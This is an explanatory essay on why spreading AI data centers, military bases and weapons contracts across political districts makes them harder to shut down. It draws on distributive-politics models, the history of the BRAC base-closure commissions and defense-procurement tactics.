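# How Spreading AI Infrastructure Across Political Districts Makes It Harder to Shut Down

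## What decommissioning means and why spreading a program protects it

Training a large artificial intelligence model and running it for millions of users takes thousands of specialized chips. Companies house these chips in data centers, which are industrial buildings with heavy power supplies, cooling, security and fast network links. The processing capacity inside them is called compute. Every data center is in a town or county, its host community, which collects local taxes from it and supplies some of its workers. Residents also elect a county board, state legislators and members of Congress.

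Decommissioning means taking a facility or system permanently out of service, including removing or reusing what is left. Decommissionability is how feasible this is in practice, technically, legally, financially and politically. On the political side, representatives whose districts gain from a facility have a reason to keep it running whatever its merits, and a program that benefits many districts gives many representatives that reason. Political scientists study this as distributive politics, the politics of spending that benefits particular places while all taxpayers share the cost. Most of the evidence is American and concerns military bases, weapons and tax breaks, because governments have been trying to close or cancel those for decades, while large AI data centers have been around for only a few years. How much of this evidence applies to AI depends first on what "shutting down" means.

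### Closing a site, stopping a system, cutting compute

Someone who proposes to shut down AI infrastructure may want to close a particular site, stop a particular AI system, or reduce the total compute available for AI. Achieving one of these aims may not achieve the others.

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data center industry, counts both the computer hardware and the supporting infrastructure (power, cooling, backup, security) as parts of a data center. The servers can be moved, so an owner can close one building, truck them to another and lose little except the location. The survey also notes that AI is only one of many uses for data centers, and that a single site may host AI alongside banking, video or messaging. Pilz and Heim considered it infeasible to separate the AI part of the industry from the rest. An order to close a site because it runs AI could therefore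 shut down ordinary services too.

A system, by contrast, is a trained model, a large file of numbers that any suitable cluster of chips can run if it holds a copy. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, rents out access to such models through a service named Bedrock. Bedrock customers could already spread their requests over several AWS regions within one part of the world, such as the United States or Europe. In September 2025, AWS extended this to regions worldwide for one model, according to its *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). AWS explains in its documentation that Bedrock selects the region that handles each request. If one region closed, the others could handle its requests as long as they had spare chips.

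The war in March 2026 was a rough test of that condition. Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS told customers to move their work to other regions, and *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) described the disruption in the first days as localized and limited. AWS groups its data centers into 39 regions, each with at least three separate zones, so that other data centers can take over when one fails. An information technology professor whom Chan interviewed warned that losing several data centers in one zone could leave too little capacity for all the work. About six weeks later, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reported that simultaneous damage had defeated the standard backup arrangements and caused trouble well beyond the region. *Amazon's Middle East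 data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (Tom's Hardware) reported that repairs would take months and that AWS was by then urging customers to use remote backups to restore anything they could not reach.

The two accounts differ on how far the damage spread, but in both the weak point is the loss of several neighboring sites at once. A planned closure would be less disruptive than a drone strike because customers would have notice and could copy their data out first. Training is harder to move than everyday use because it needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, and only some data centers can host such a cluster. A developer that lost its main training site could resume from a saved copy only if another cluster of similar size were available.

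Cutting total compute requires more than either of the other aims. It means closing sites faster than companies open new ones and preventing the closed sites' chips from being reused elsewhere.

In the United States different people hold the power to order each of these.

| | Close a site | Stop a system | Cut total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes, subject to contracts with customers, lenders and power suppliers | Yes, if nobody else holds a copy of the model | Its own share only |
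| County or city | Controls zoning and permits for new sites; has little power over a lawful site already running | No practical power | Can refuse new sites within its borders |
| State | Can change tax, utility and environmental rules; forced closure of a lawful site would invite claims for compensation | Can restrict use within the state unless federal law overrides it | Within its borders only |
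| Congress | Can close federal sites or withhold their money; can regulate private ones | Can restrict or ban it by statute | Can set national limits by statute |
| President | Can direct federal agencies within the law; needs authority from Congress over private sites | Can tell agencies to stop using it; needs authority from Congress to stop private use | Can use powers Congress has delegated, such as export controls on chips |

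The Supreme Court has enforced the limit on presidents. In 1952 it ruled against Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it.

A representative whose district collects taxes from a data center has a reason to defend the site and its power supply, but much less reason to defend the model running there, since the same building can run another. Distributive politics therefore most directly protects sites from closure. It also protects total compute to the extent that a cut would empty buildings, but it gives a single AI system hardly any protection.

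### Concentrated benefits and shared costs

The economist Mancur Olson's work helps explain why a legislature would keep paying for something that costs the country more than it returns. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that the members of a large group will not act together for a goal they all share unless someone forces them to or rewards them separately for taking part. Each member bears the full burden of his own effort, enjoys the result whether or not he helped, and is very unlikely to change the outcome. In a later summary, *collective action*, Olson (2008) noted that each member of a group of ten identical members receives a tenth of the benefit of what he does for the group, while in a group of a million he receives a millionth. Two big firms will lobby for a subsidy to their industry, but most of the taxpayers who fund it belong to no organization that would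 fight it.

Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen (1981), in *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs*, gave this imbalance a geographic form. Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues (2021), in *Supplementary Materials for “The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending”*, set out the model in a few lines. A local project of size *x* yields a benefit *b*. It has three costs: money spent inside the district (*c₁*), money spent outside it (*c₂*), and side effects such as higher local prices (*c₃*). Someone deciding for the whole country would subtract all three costs from the benefit and stop enlarging the project once an extra dollar of benefit cost an extra dollar. A legislator for one of *n* districts that share taxes equally has a different sum to maximize:

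*N(x) = b(x) + c₁(x) − (1/n)[c₁(x) + c₂(x)] − c₃(x)*

The district now pays only 1/*n* of the bill, so with 435 districts a $100 million project costs its taxpayers about $230,000. The money spent locally, *c₁*, now counts as a gain instead of a cost, because to the legislator it means contracts and wages for constituents. Both changes push the legislator toward a bigger project than the country as a whole would choose.

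A simplified example shows how the idea applies to a program's survival as well as a project's size. Suppose a program costs $435 million a year, $1 million from each of the 435 districts of the House of Representatives, and returns $261 million in local benefits. The country loses $174 million a year wherever those benefits go. If officials divide them evenly among 218 districts, the smallest possible majority, each of those districts receives about $1.2 million for its $1 million and gains about $0.2 million. The other 217 lose $1 million each. If members vote according to whether their own district gains or loses, the program survives by 218 votes to 217.

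| Districts that share the benefits | Benefit to each | Net result for each | Districts that come out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $261 million | gain of $260 million | 1 |
| 218 | about $1.2 million | gain of about $0.2 million | 218 |
| 261 | $1 million | zero | none |
| 435 | $0.6 million | loss of $0.4 million | none |

If the whole program is in one district, that district gains enormously, but its representative is the program's only defender and loses 434 to 1. Spreading the program too thinly also fails, because a district won't be won over by a share of the benefits smaller than its tax bill. Let *r* be benefits as a fraction of cost, here 0.6. The benefits then total 435*r* million dollars, and a district needs more than one million dollars of them to come out ahead, so at most 435*r* districts can. A majority requires *r* to be at least slightly above one half. A program that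 returns less than that cannot win on local benefits alone, wherever it is placed.

Legislators can reach the same result with many small projects by logrolling, which means trading votes for each other's local spending. The same program could be split into 218 projects, each costing about $2 million and returning about $1.2 million to its own district. If legislators voted on each project separately, every one would lose 434 to 1, even though it would cost each of the other districts less than $5,000. If the 218 sponsors agree to vote for all the projects together, the bundle passes, and each sponsor's district pays $1 million in total and gets back $1.2 million. A district left out of the bargain still pays its share but receives nothing, so legislators have a motive to prefer a rule under which every district gets something.

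Vote trading can also protect what already exists. *Institutional Underpinnings of Parochialism* (Twight, 1989), a study of military base closures, quotes 1985 testimony by Lawrence Korb, then an assistant secretary of defense. Korb said that members of Congress had called him at least ten times to say that their vote on another matter depended on his dropping a cutback. Twight doubts that all such resistance is cynical. In her account, many legislators believe they owe it to their constituents to defend local jobs, even when they dislike the waste. Congress later weakened these separate bargains by voting on closures as a package.

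### How well the theory holds up

The table treats each district as one person who notices a loss of $1 million. A congressional district has roughly 760,000 residents, so the loss is about $1.30 per person, and by Olson's reasoning almost nobody will organize over that. The lone defender of a concentrated program may therefore do much better than 434 to 1 suggests, because the other 434 hardly care. Protection thus depends on how a program's benefits are concentrated among people as well as across districts. The best-protected program gives a few firms or workers a large stake and places them in many districts. Cloud computing partly fits this description. Pilz and Heim put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about two thirds of the cloud market in 2023, and three companies can organize easily.

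The ceiling of 435*r* also doesn't always hold, because in the 1981 model a legislator counts local spending as a gain in itself. Suppose the program's managers spend the whole $435 million evenly, $1 million in each district. Each legislator then counts $1 million of spending and $0.6 million of benefits against $1 million of tax, so all 435 districts appear to come out ahead, even though the program loses the country $174 million.

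Researchers have mostly tested a related claim, known as the "law of 1/n", that legislatures with more districts spend more. *The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending* (Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues, 2022) pooled 30 studies and found no robust effect in either direction. Support was moderate for single-chamber legislatures and for upper houses. The four studies with the strictest design, which compare places just above and just below a cutoff, all found that more legislators were associated with lower spending. These results are a reason not to treat the 1981 model as an established law of budgets. They are less informative about whether a program becomes safer when more districts share in it, since the studies compared legislatures with different numbers of seats, not programs spread across different numbers of districts.

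How well spreading protects a program also depends on both chambers of the legislature. Chen and Malhotra (2007), in *The Law of k/n*, found that spending in American states rises with the number of state senators and falls as the number of house members per senator goes up. They argue that because several house members share one senate district, each can claim only part of the credit for a project there. In Congress, the nine most populous states have 221 House seats, enough for a majority, but only 18 of the 100 senators, so a program spread over 218 districts can still be very vulnerable in the Senate.

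Brueckner, Craig and Lee (2019) offer a more direct test in *Samuelson Meets Federalism*. They start from a textbook cartoon in which a general boasts that a new fighter jet is impervious to attack because every congressional district makes parts for it. They note that a fighter differs from a local road because the whole country values defense. In their model, a bare majority of districts takes more than an equal share of production and then votes to buy too much of the good, because the extra wages make it look cheap to them. In one case with 15 districts, the eight in the majority each take 10.6 percent of production instead of an equal 6.7 percent, and the country buys 8.8 percent too much. When all districts have equal shares, the country in the model buys the right amount, so spreading production does not by itself prove waste.

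Brueckner and colleagues then examined 2,627 federal grant programs between 1983 and 2010. A program whose money was 1 percent less concentrated among the states had, on average, 1.28 percent more to spend. About two thirds of that association disappeared once they accounted for the number of states that received any money, and among programs that reached at least 26 states, concentration between states no longer made a clear difference. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a program may reach more places because it is large. The data cover grants but not weapons purchases or private buildings, and they measure how much Congress spends. Only actual attempts at closure can show whether Congress will close something.

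The arithmetic also leaves out much else. Members vote by ideology and party as well as by their district's net gain or loss, and a committee chair has more influence than one vote in 435. Districts do not pay equal taxes. Corporate lobbying can save a program that few districts support. Some districts are harmed by the facilities they host, through noise, water use or higher power bills, and their representatives may want those facilities closed. A program may also be worth its cost to the nation, in which case broad support for it needs no special explanation.

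The costs of AI data centers are also distributed differently. Private companies pay for most of them, so closing one would not return $1 million to every district. The public bears the revenue lost to tax breaks, part of the cost of new power lines and power plants, and any risk from the AI systems themselves. That risk is the most widely dispersed of the three because it falls on everyone, including many people outside the country who cannot vote in it.

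### Deliberate and incidental spread

Political engineering is the practice of placing a program's contracts in many congressional districts to make the program hard to cancel. Data centers have mostly spread for other reasons. Pilz and Heim found that most are near large cities, where a short distance to users keeps delays low. They also found that companies were putting the largest ones in more remote places to get the land and power they need. The need for high-speed fiber further limits where data centers can be built.

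A planner seeking votes would give a modest share to slightly more than half the districts, taking care to include those whose representatives control the budget. Companies seeking power, land and fiber instead cluster many sites in a few places and build none in many others. In Congress, a cluster has few defenders with a large stake, as in the top row of the table. In its own county or state, it may supply so much revenue that hardly anyone in office will vote against it. Spreading sites according to power and land should therefore protect them better against local and state governments than against the federal government, at least until companies build in many more districts.

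The reasons for choosing a site matter less once the facility is running. A representative has the same jobs and tax revenue to defend whether political lobbying or access to electricity determined the location, and a company that chose its sites for cheap power can still tell legislators how many people it employs in their districts when a bill threatens it. A map of the sites isn't enough to show that a company or agency spread them for political protection. That would take its own planning documents, or a pattern of locations that cost more and served no technical purpose.

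## Closing military bases by commission

Military bases have long been spread across many congressional districts, but their safety from closure has varied widely. The Defense Department closed them almost at will in the 1960s, closed no major ones between 1977 and 1988, and then closed or shrank hundreds under a procedure called Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC). A realignment moves units or work between bases without completely shutting either. The locations of the bases cannot explain such large swings, but the laws on who had to do what before a base could close explain much of them.

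### How the 1977 law stopped closures without forbidding them

Twight describes how, in the 1960s, the Defense Department would announce a list of bases to close, legislators from the affected districts would protest at hearings, and the department would close the bases anyway. In November 1964, two weeks after a presidential election, Robert McNamara, the defense secretary since 1961, marked 95 installations for closure in one announcement. Congress responded with a bill requiring the department to wait 120 days before acting, but President Johnson vetoed it. In 1965 he signed a law that required a wait of only 30 days, and only for bases with more than 250 personnel. It covered 16 of the 127 domestic installations in the next announcement.

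After the Vietnam War, the department proposed 274 closures and realignments in 1973 and another 147 in 1976, and Congress again tried to restrict them. President Ford vetoed a bill that would have imposed a one-year delay. Within three months Congress sent him a version with a 60-day delay, which he signed. The shorter delay made little difference because the new law also required an environmental study that would take at least a year. In 1977 Congress made the restrictions permanent as section 2687 of title 10 of the U.S. Code.

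Section 2687 allowed closures, but the department first had to announce that a base was a candidate, complete the environmental study, send Congress a detailed justification, and then wait. The announcement gave the base's defenders early warning, and the justification gave them material for hearings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025), opponents could also go to court over the environmental findings or argue that the assessments were inadequate. Court challenges delayed the closure of Rickenbacker Air Force Base in Ohio by six years. To consolidate its basic helicopter training at one fort, the department had to write five environmental impact statements. It also needed Congress to pay for new buildings where the displaced units were going, so a committee could stop a closure by refusing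 the money.

Loring Air Force Base in northern Maine shows how these tools worked together. In 1976 the department proposed to cut the base by 83 percent. Maine's congressional delegation helped lead the push for the restriction Congress passed that year. When the department confirmed its decision in 1979, the delegation threatened to seek a law protecting Loring by name. It then obtained large construction projects at the base that the department did not want. By 1985 Korb, the assistant defense secretary, told Congress that closing Loring no longer made sense because of all the new construction there.

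Korb also reported that over the previous ten years, a period that began shortly before the restriction, the department had studied 24 major bases as primary candidates for closure and had closed eight. Congressional action, or the threat of it, had saved most of the other sixteen. The department submitted no new packages of closures between 1979 and 1985. When Congress simplified the procedure in 1985 and the Air Force offered Mather Air Force Base in California, Congress banned spending even on a study of closing it.

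Members wanted control over closures partly to protect local jobs, but also because many believed that defense secretaries used closures to punish opponents and win votes for the military budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* quotes Representative Richard Armey, a Texas Republican, as saying that administrations of both parties had used closings as leverage over members. A workable procedure would therefore have to restrain the Pentagon as well as Congress.

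### The BRAC procedure

Armey sponsored the bill that became the Base Closure and Realignment Act of 1988. It created a temporary commission of twelve members, appointed by the defense secretary, to draw up a list. The secretary had to accept every recommendation or none, which prevented him from sparing his allies. Congress could reject the list only as a whole. The act also exempted the listed bases from section 2687 and created a special account to pay for the moves, so the department no longer had to ask for money project by project. The commission recommended changes at 145 installations, including 86 complete closures. In 1989 a resolution to reject the list failed in the House, 43 to 381.

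The defense secretary, Richard Cheney, then tried to do without a commission. He issued his own list in January 1990, and Les Aspin, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, rejected it because too many of the bases were in Democratic districts. Later that year Congress created three more commissions, for 1991, 1993 and 1995, years without federal elections. The 1991 round went through these steps:

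1. **Criteria.** The Pentagon published its proposed criteria in November 1990, took public comments and issued a final version in February. The criteria covered military value, the time needed for savings to exceed costs, and the effects on local economies and the environment. Congress could have rejected them but did not.
2. **The Pentagon's list.** Cheney announced his proposals on April 12. They had to fit the department's plan for the future size of its forces.
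3. **Audit.** In May the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported to Congress and the commission on how the department had made its choices.
4. **The commission.** Eight members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, held public hearings around the country. They could add bases to the list or remove them. On July 1 they recommended 82 closures and realignments.
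5. **The president.** George H. W. Bush approved the list on July 10. He could instead have sent it back once for revision. If he had refused the revised list too, the round would have ended.
6. **Congress.** Both chambers had 45 days to pass a joint resolution rejecting the whole list, with no amendments. On July 30 the House voted the resolution down, 364 to 60, so the Senate did not need to vote.
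7. **Closure by default.** Since Congress had not rejected the list, the department had to carry it out, starting within two years and finishing within about six.

Under section 2687, a base's defenders could keep it open by delaying. BRAC made closure the default, so they had to assemble majorities in both chambers within 45 days to stop it. They probably needed two thirds of each chamber to override a veto, because a joint resolution goes to the president for signature, and a president who has just approved a list is likely to veto a resolution rejecting it.

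In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that judges could not review the president's decision to close bases under the 1990 act. Justice David Souter wrote in a separate opinion, joined by three colleagues, that Congress had meant to restrict itself and had not meant to let judges break up the package of closures. Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania, who had argued the case for the losing side, then proposed allowing lawsuits when officials had fraudulently concealed information. The Senate set his amendment aside after opponents warned that nearly every aggrieved community would sue.

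Under these rules, the 1991 commission recommended closing Loring. Members spoke at length against the decision on the House floor, but the House let the list stand. Maine's delegation still had strong reasons to fight the closure, but it could no longer use the methods that had worked before. The end of the Cold War had also weakened the case for keeping bases of every kind, so the procedure does not fully explain the outcome.

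### Why a package helps

Suppose that each closure saves every one of the 435 House districts $1 million and costs the district that hosts the base $50 million. The country gains $385 million from each closure, but the host of a single closed base is $49 million worse off. If *n* bases close, each in a different district, a host receives *n* million dollars in savings and still loses $50 million:

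*host's net result = (n − 50) × $1 million*

| Bases on the list | Net result for each host | Gain for every other district |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | loss of $49 million | $1 million |
| 50 | zero | $50 million |
| 51 | gain of $1 million | $51 million |
| 100 | gain of $50 million | $100 million |

Once more than 50 bases are on the list, even the hosts gain on balance. But a long list is not enough, because each host would gain more if its own base came off. With 100 bases listed, a host gains $50 million if its base closes and $99 million if its base alone is exempted. The exemption is worth $49 million however long the list is, so members have a motive to trade votes for exemptions. If all 100 hosts win exemptions, no base closes and no host gains anything. The ban on amendments prevents that trade by making Congress accept or reject the whole list.

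The calculation rests on strong assumptions. Like the example of the $435 million program, it treats each district as one person, although a closure hurts particular workers, landlords and shopkeepers. It also counts the savings as going back to the districts, although the department may spend them on other things. Finally, it leaves out the delay before the savings begin. The 1991 commission expected its list to cost $4.1 billion between 1992 and 1997 and to save about $1.5 billion a year only after that. By then, many of the members who voted on the list would have faced three elections.

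The predicted savings were also small relative to the number of districts. The 1988 commission estimated that its entire list of closures would save $5.6 billion in present value over twenty years, or about $13 million per district. A host district that lost $50 million would still have been $37 million worse off, so the package did not leave hosts better off overall if their losses were anywhere near that size.

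A simpler explanation, that the package worked mainly by isolating the losers, fits the vote better. The 86 complete closures could affect only a minority of districts, and members from the other districts got some savings and the relief of having escaped. Before 1988, a member might protect a colleague's base, hoping for the same favor later. Once the list was final, members whose bases were not on it no longer needed that favor. On this reading, the list had to be short enough to leave the losers outnumbered, whereas in the invented example it has to be long to win over the hosts.

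BRAC began with an owner that wanted to close bases and keep the savings. The owner of a private data center normally wants to keep it open, so a similar commission for computing would need to offer legislators some benefit other than savings.

### What five rounds cost and saved

Congress authorized a fifth round in 2005. Each round cut the department's infrastructure by about 5 percent on average, measured by the cost of replacing the buildings. Together, the rounds marked 424 bases or parts of bases for closure or realignment, a large result after more than a decade with no major closures. But the first four rounds took place while the armed forces were shrinking, and many bases had lost much of their purpose.

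GAO found that the department had spent $64.5 billion on the five rounds of base closures through fiscal 2020, 50 percent more than the $43 billion the commissions had first estimated. Part of the overrun came from cleaning up contamination that nobody had fully counted, or in some cases could have identified, when the estimates were made.

The savings are harder to establish. The department has put them at $12 billion a year. At that rate the program would recover its $64.5 billion cost in five to six years, and at half that rate it would take about eleven. GAO concluded in 2022 that the older savings estimates were probably no longer valid, and the department acknowledged that it lacked complete records of how it had calculated them. The 2005 commission called the Pentagon's forecast of $49 billion in net savings over twenty years from the 2005 round "vastly overestimated".

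A base listed for closure did not always go out of use, either. Business Executives for National Security, a Washington study group, claimed in 1994 that 26 of the 67 major bases scheduled for closure had reopened or had never closed. At Carswell Air Force Base in Texas, for example, the Navy took over after the Air Force left. The group put the cost of maintaining Carswell at $197 million a year. The department agreed that the base was still running, but it put the cost at $15 million and said the Navy had saved money by moving units there from three other stations.

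### How much politics remained

Political influence on closures was strong even when the Pentagon was free to choose which bases to close. The political scientist Douglas Arnold, whose work Twight summarizes, found that between 1952 and 1974, Army and Air Force bases were more than twice as likely to close if their representatives did not sit on the military committees, even after he accounted for the bases' size. Committee members may have represented more useful bases, so the comparison does not prove that their influence saved the bases. But it suggests that a few well-placed defenders can matter more than the number of districts involved.

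The commissions were supposed to end this, but the complaints continued. Representative Joseph Moakley of Massachusetts said of the 1991 list that "Democratic strongholds" seemed to have suffered most. Cheney replied that he did not know how the bases divided between the parties. GAO audited that round and found the Army's choices well supported and the Air Force's adequately documented. The Navy's records were so poor that the auditors could not independently judge the military value of its bases, which left outsiders unable to rule out favoritism.

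The commissioners had some independence from the Pentagon. In 1991 they kept open four bases that Cheney had wanted to close and decided to shrink two others, Fort Dix in New Jersey and Fort Chaffee in Arkansas, instead of shutting them. In 1993 they considered 70 additional bases but changed little. In 1995 the Air Force wanted to keep all five of its big maintenance depots, but the commissioners voted to close two of them, McClellan in California and Kelly in Texas. Such changes could reflect better analysis or effective lobbying, and the lists alone are not enough to tell which.

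The 1995 round also showed that a president could accept the list and still soften its effects. California's two senators urged Bill Clinton to reject the commission's report. Clinton accepted it but announced that private contractors would take over much of the work at McClellan and Kelly, which would keep jobs in two states that were very important to his reelection. Republicans accused him of breaking the bargain.

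House votes on the closure lists are weak evidence of what members wanted. About one member in ten voted to reject the 1988 list, and about one in seven voted to reject the 1991 list. Members with a threatened base could vote to reject a list to please their constituents, knowing that it would survive, and members who disliked a particular closure could not vote against it alone. The margins do show that members with threatened bases could not recruit many allies under these rules.

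### What happened to the towns

House committee staff estimated that Cheney's 1991 closure proposals would eliminate about 70,000 military and civilian positions by 1997, and the chairman of the 1995 commission put the job losses from his list at 94,000. Reviewing the first four rounds, the Congressional Research Service judged that many communities, though by no means all, appeared to be succeeding in replacing defense jobs and finding new uses for the land. Its assessment does not separate the effect of the closures from the general growth of the economy in the 1990s.

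Some of the obstacles were practical. Federal law prevented the department from handing over land before it had dealt with the pollution, but towns wanted the land at once. Old sewers, wiring and buildings often fell short of civilian standards. Neighboring governments also fought over the closed bases. At one base on the 1988 list, lawsuits among local jurisdictions held up a reuse plan until February 1995, more than two years after the base closed. In 2023 the department still had land to dispose of at 42 former bases.

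Congress responded by reducing the cost of closures to host communities. The Defense Department had hoped to raise $4.1 billion by selling closed bases. By 1994, when GAO reviewed the reuse plans for 37 of them, the forecast had fallen to $1.2 billion, mainly because most of the property was remaining under federal ownership or going free to states and localities. A fiscal 1994 law let the department transfer land to local redevelopment authorities at or below market value. For fiscal 2018 through 2024, Congress provided about $1.06 billion more than the department requested for closed bases, largely to speed up their cleanup.

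In the invented example, aid that reduces a host's loss from $50 million to $30 million lowers the break-even point from 50 bases to 30. The aid also uses up some of the savings that justified the closures. Landowners near an AI data center could face a similar reuse problem, though the contamination would usually be much milder than on an old airfield or shipyard.

### Why there has been no round since 2005

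The Pentagon asked for another round of base closures with every budget from fiscal 2013 to fiscal 2018. Congress refused each time, and as of May 2025 the department had not asked again. The last request, made in 2017, was for a round in fiscal 2021. Gould (2017) reported in *Inhofe* that a leading Republican called that round a bad idea, although a leading Democrat supported it.

Disappointment with the 2005 round was one reason for the refusals. It took place during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when forces were stable or growing, and its savings came slowly. Representative Rob Wittman of Virginia, explaining his opposition in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *BRAC Logic*, said that the 2005 round would not save any money until 2018. He wanted the Pentagon to settle the size of its forces and review its overseas bases before another round. The savings were indeed slow, though a member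 with bases to protect also has an interest in making this argument.

The Pentagon also struggled to show how much it could close. Its 2017 report classified 22 percent of its infrastructure as excess, including 33 percent of the Army's and 32 percent of the Air Force's. GAO concluded that the method behind these figures could not give Congress a reasonable estimate. The department changed its approach and explained in its 2020 report why totals mislead. A base might have 14 battalion headquarters, each in its own building and using only 80 percent of the space. The spare space adds up to 2.8 headquarters, but no building has room for another battalion. In a 2025 briefing, the Army reported a surplus of roughly two million square feet and a shortage of about the same size, with the surplus in the wrong places.

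This means that Congress could decline to start a round without rejecting any credible estimate of its savings, though the evidence does not show that every base is necessary. The default that made BRAC effective applies only after Congress votes to create a commission, which it is not required to do. The authority for the last round expired in 2006, leaving section 2687 in force.

The current version of that section, in *Title 10—Armed Forces* of the U.S. Code, applies to bases with at least 300 authorized civilian jobs. Before closing one, the department must notify the armed services committees in its annual budget request, submit its evaluation, and wait 30 legislative days or 60 calendar days, whichever is longer. The president can bypass these rules by certifying that national security or a military emergency requires the closure. GAO reported that Pentagon officials preferred BRAC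 and expected no future closures under the section.

The same report describes a way around it. Abolishing Joint Forces Command, a headquarters in Virginia, was legally easier for the Pentagon than closing the installation that housed it. The command employed 1,058 of the roughly 3,200 civilians there. The department eliminated many of those positions through a reduction in force, which the section does not cover, and the remaining moves were too small to trigger the section.

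In 2018 Congress also allowed a governor to ask the defense secretary to close a base in the state, provided that the local governments support the request and there is a detailed plan for the land. The secretary must certify that the savings will exceed the costs within five years, and the whole program may cost no more than $2 billion. Requiring state and local consent avoids a fight with those governments, but it means the program offers little help with closing a base they want to keep.

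Some communities that host bases now prefer a formal round of closures. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told reporters that the Association of Defense Communities, which lobbies for places with a large military presence, had urged Congress to "do a BRAC". He explained that these communities considered a steady loss of jobs and staff worse, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. There is still demand for new bases, however. In October 2026 the Pentagon invited states to compete for what would be the first newly built domestic installation since the 1980s, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon wants states to bid on the ‘next great American base’* (2026).

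### Laws that protect sites by name

Congress can also protect a single site by adding a clause to the annual defense bill, which is so large and so hard to veto that the clause usually passes unnoticed. In 1967, Congress prohibited the Navy from closing a dairy farm in Maryland that supplied the Naval Academy, although government auditors had found that buying commercial milk would save $83,803 a year. Such bans are not always about local jobs. Recent spending laws have barred the closure of the naval base at Guantanamo Bay in Cuba, which is not in any congressional district.

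Members of Congress have recently focused on hospitals and Army factories. In 2025 the Pentagon announced a plan to restructure 50 medical facilities and move 200,000 military family members and retirees to private care. In December 2025 President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 defense act. According to the Association of Defense Communities' *Congress to Oversee Military Hospital Restructuring* (2025), the act required the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the services' surgeons general to review future changes and report to Congress on their effect on military readiness. Like the 1977 law, it left closure legal but added work and delay.

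For the Army's own arsenals, depots and ammunition plants, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2296* (2025), a committee version of the fiscal 2026 defense bill, went further and prohibited their closure. That section may not have become law, because the two chambers negotiated a new text before the final votes. During those talks, Senator Grassley of Iowa and other lawmakers asked the negotiators to keep a pilot program giving preference to contractors that work with Army arsenals such as Rock Island, on the Illinois side of the Mississippi. Steady work protects an arsenal even without a ban on closure, because it makes it harder to argue that the arsenal is idle. When the House passed the final bill, the Office of Congressman Eric Sorensen's *House Passes Defense Bill, Sorensen Highlights Wins for Rock Island Arsenal* (2025) credited him with provisions to protect jobs at Rock Island.

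The proposals for fiscal 2027 are stronger. A House draft would halt closures and service cuts at military hospitals and clinics (Kime, 2026, *Draft defense bill would halt cuts, closures of military health facilities*). Provisions publicized by the Office of Congressman Eric Sorensen would ban the closure of the Rock Island Arsenal Museum and require the Army to notify Congress before cutting the arsenal's workload by more than 10 percent. These were still proposals in July 2026. The House passed its bill that month by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate had yet to act (Breaking Defense, 2026, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*).

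## Weapons contracts spread across congressional districts

A weapons program can have allies across Congress from the start, because its manufacturer divides the work among hundreds of suppliers in different districts. A military base has one location, so the members of Congress who represent it must find allies in places that gain nothing from it. Critics of the Pentagon often say political engineering has made the F-35 fighter impossible to cancel. Lockheed Martin's earlier fighter, the F-22, also had suppliers in most states, but Congress stopped buying it in 2009.

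### Low forecasts and spread contracts

In the influential *Defense Power Games*, Franklin Spinney (1990), a civilian analyst in the defense secretary's office, described two tactics that make weapons programs hard to cancel. Front loading means starting a program with a modest sum while playing down what it will cost later. Political engineering means spreading the program's money and jobs across many important districts, so that voters there already depend on them when the full cost becomes clear.

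Front loading is possible because the Pentagon plans five years ahead while Congress appropriates money one year at a time. According to Spinney, Pentagon planners in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that total budgets would grow faster than before, that spending on new weapons would grow faster still, and that each weapon would become cheaper as factories gained experience. These assumptions let the Pentagon plan more programs than it could afford. The plan for 1983 to 1987 called for investment, mostly in weapons, to grow 12 percent a year after inflation, or 76 percent over five years. Congress provided growth of about 4 percent a year, or 22 percent over the same period. Even so, the Pentagon canceled only one major program in those years, the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, and did so because the gun performed badly. It kept other programs going by buying fewer weapons each year.

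Spinney later compared 26 years of procurement plans with what the Pentagon bought. His testimony to a House subcommittee, *Statement* (Spinney, 2002), used the Navy's F-18 fighter as an example. The Pentagon had planned to buy 150 to 200 a year but never bought more than 84. It fell short because each plane cost more than planners had predicted, even though the F-18 received more money than planned during its first six years of production.

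Front loading can keep a program going without political engineering. Suppose Congress approves 100 aircraft that it values at $12 billion because the Pentagon forecasts a total cost of $10 billion. After the Pentagon has spent $4 billion on development and factories, the expected total rises to $15 billion. Congress would not have started the program at that price, but the remaining $11 billion will buy aircraft worth $12 billion, so even a legislator with no local interest should vote to finish it. If the expected total instead rises to $18 billion, finishing will cost $14 billion, and an impartial legislator would cancel. Local jobs make a difference only in this second case. A program's survival after a large overrun is therefore weak evidence that local contracts saved it.

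Spinney argued that complicated weapons suit both tactics, since their costs are hard to predict and they have more parts to subcontract. His evidence that forecasts were too low is stronger than his evidence that officials lowered them on purpose. Even honest forecasts for approved programs would be too low on average if Congress tended to approve the programs that looked cheapest, because those would often be the ones whose costs had been underestimated. But at least one official described the tactic openly. In 1982 Navy secretary John Lehman told a critic that it was "too late" to stop his 600-ship fleet "because we front-loaded the budget." But Congress appropriated far less than the plan required, and the fleet never reached 600 ships.

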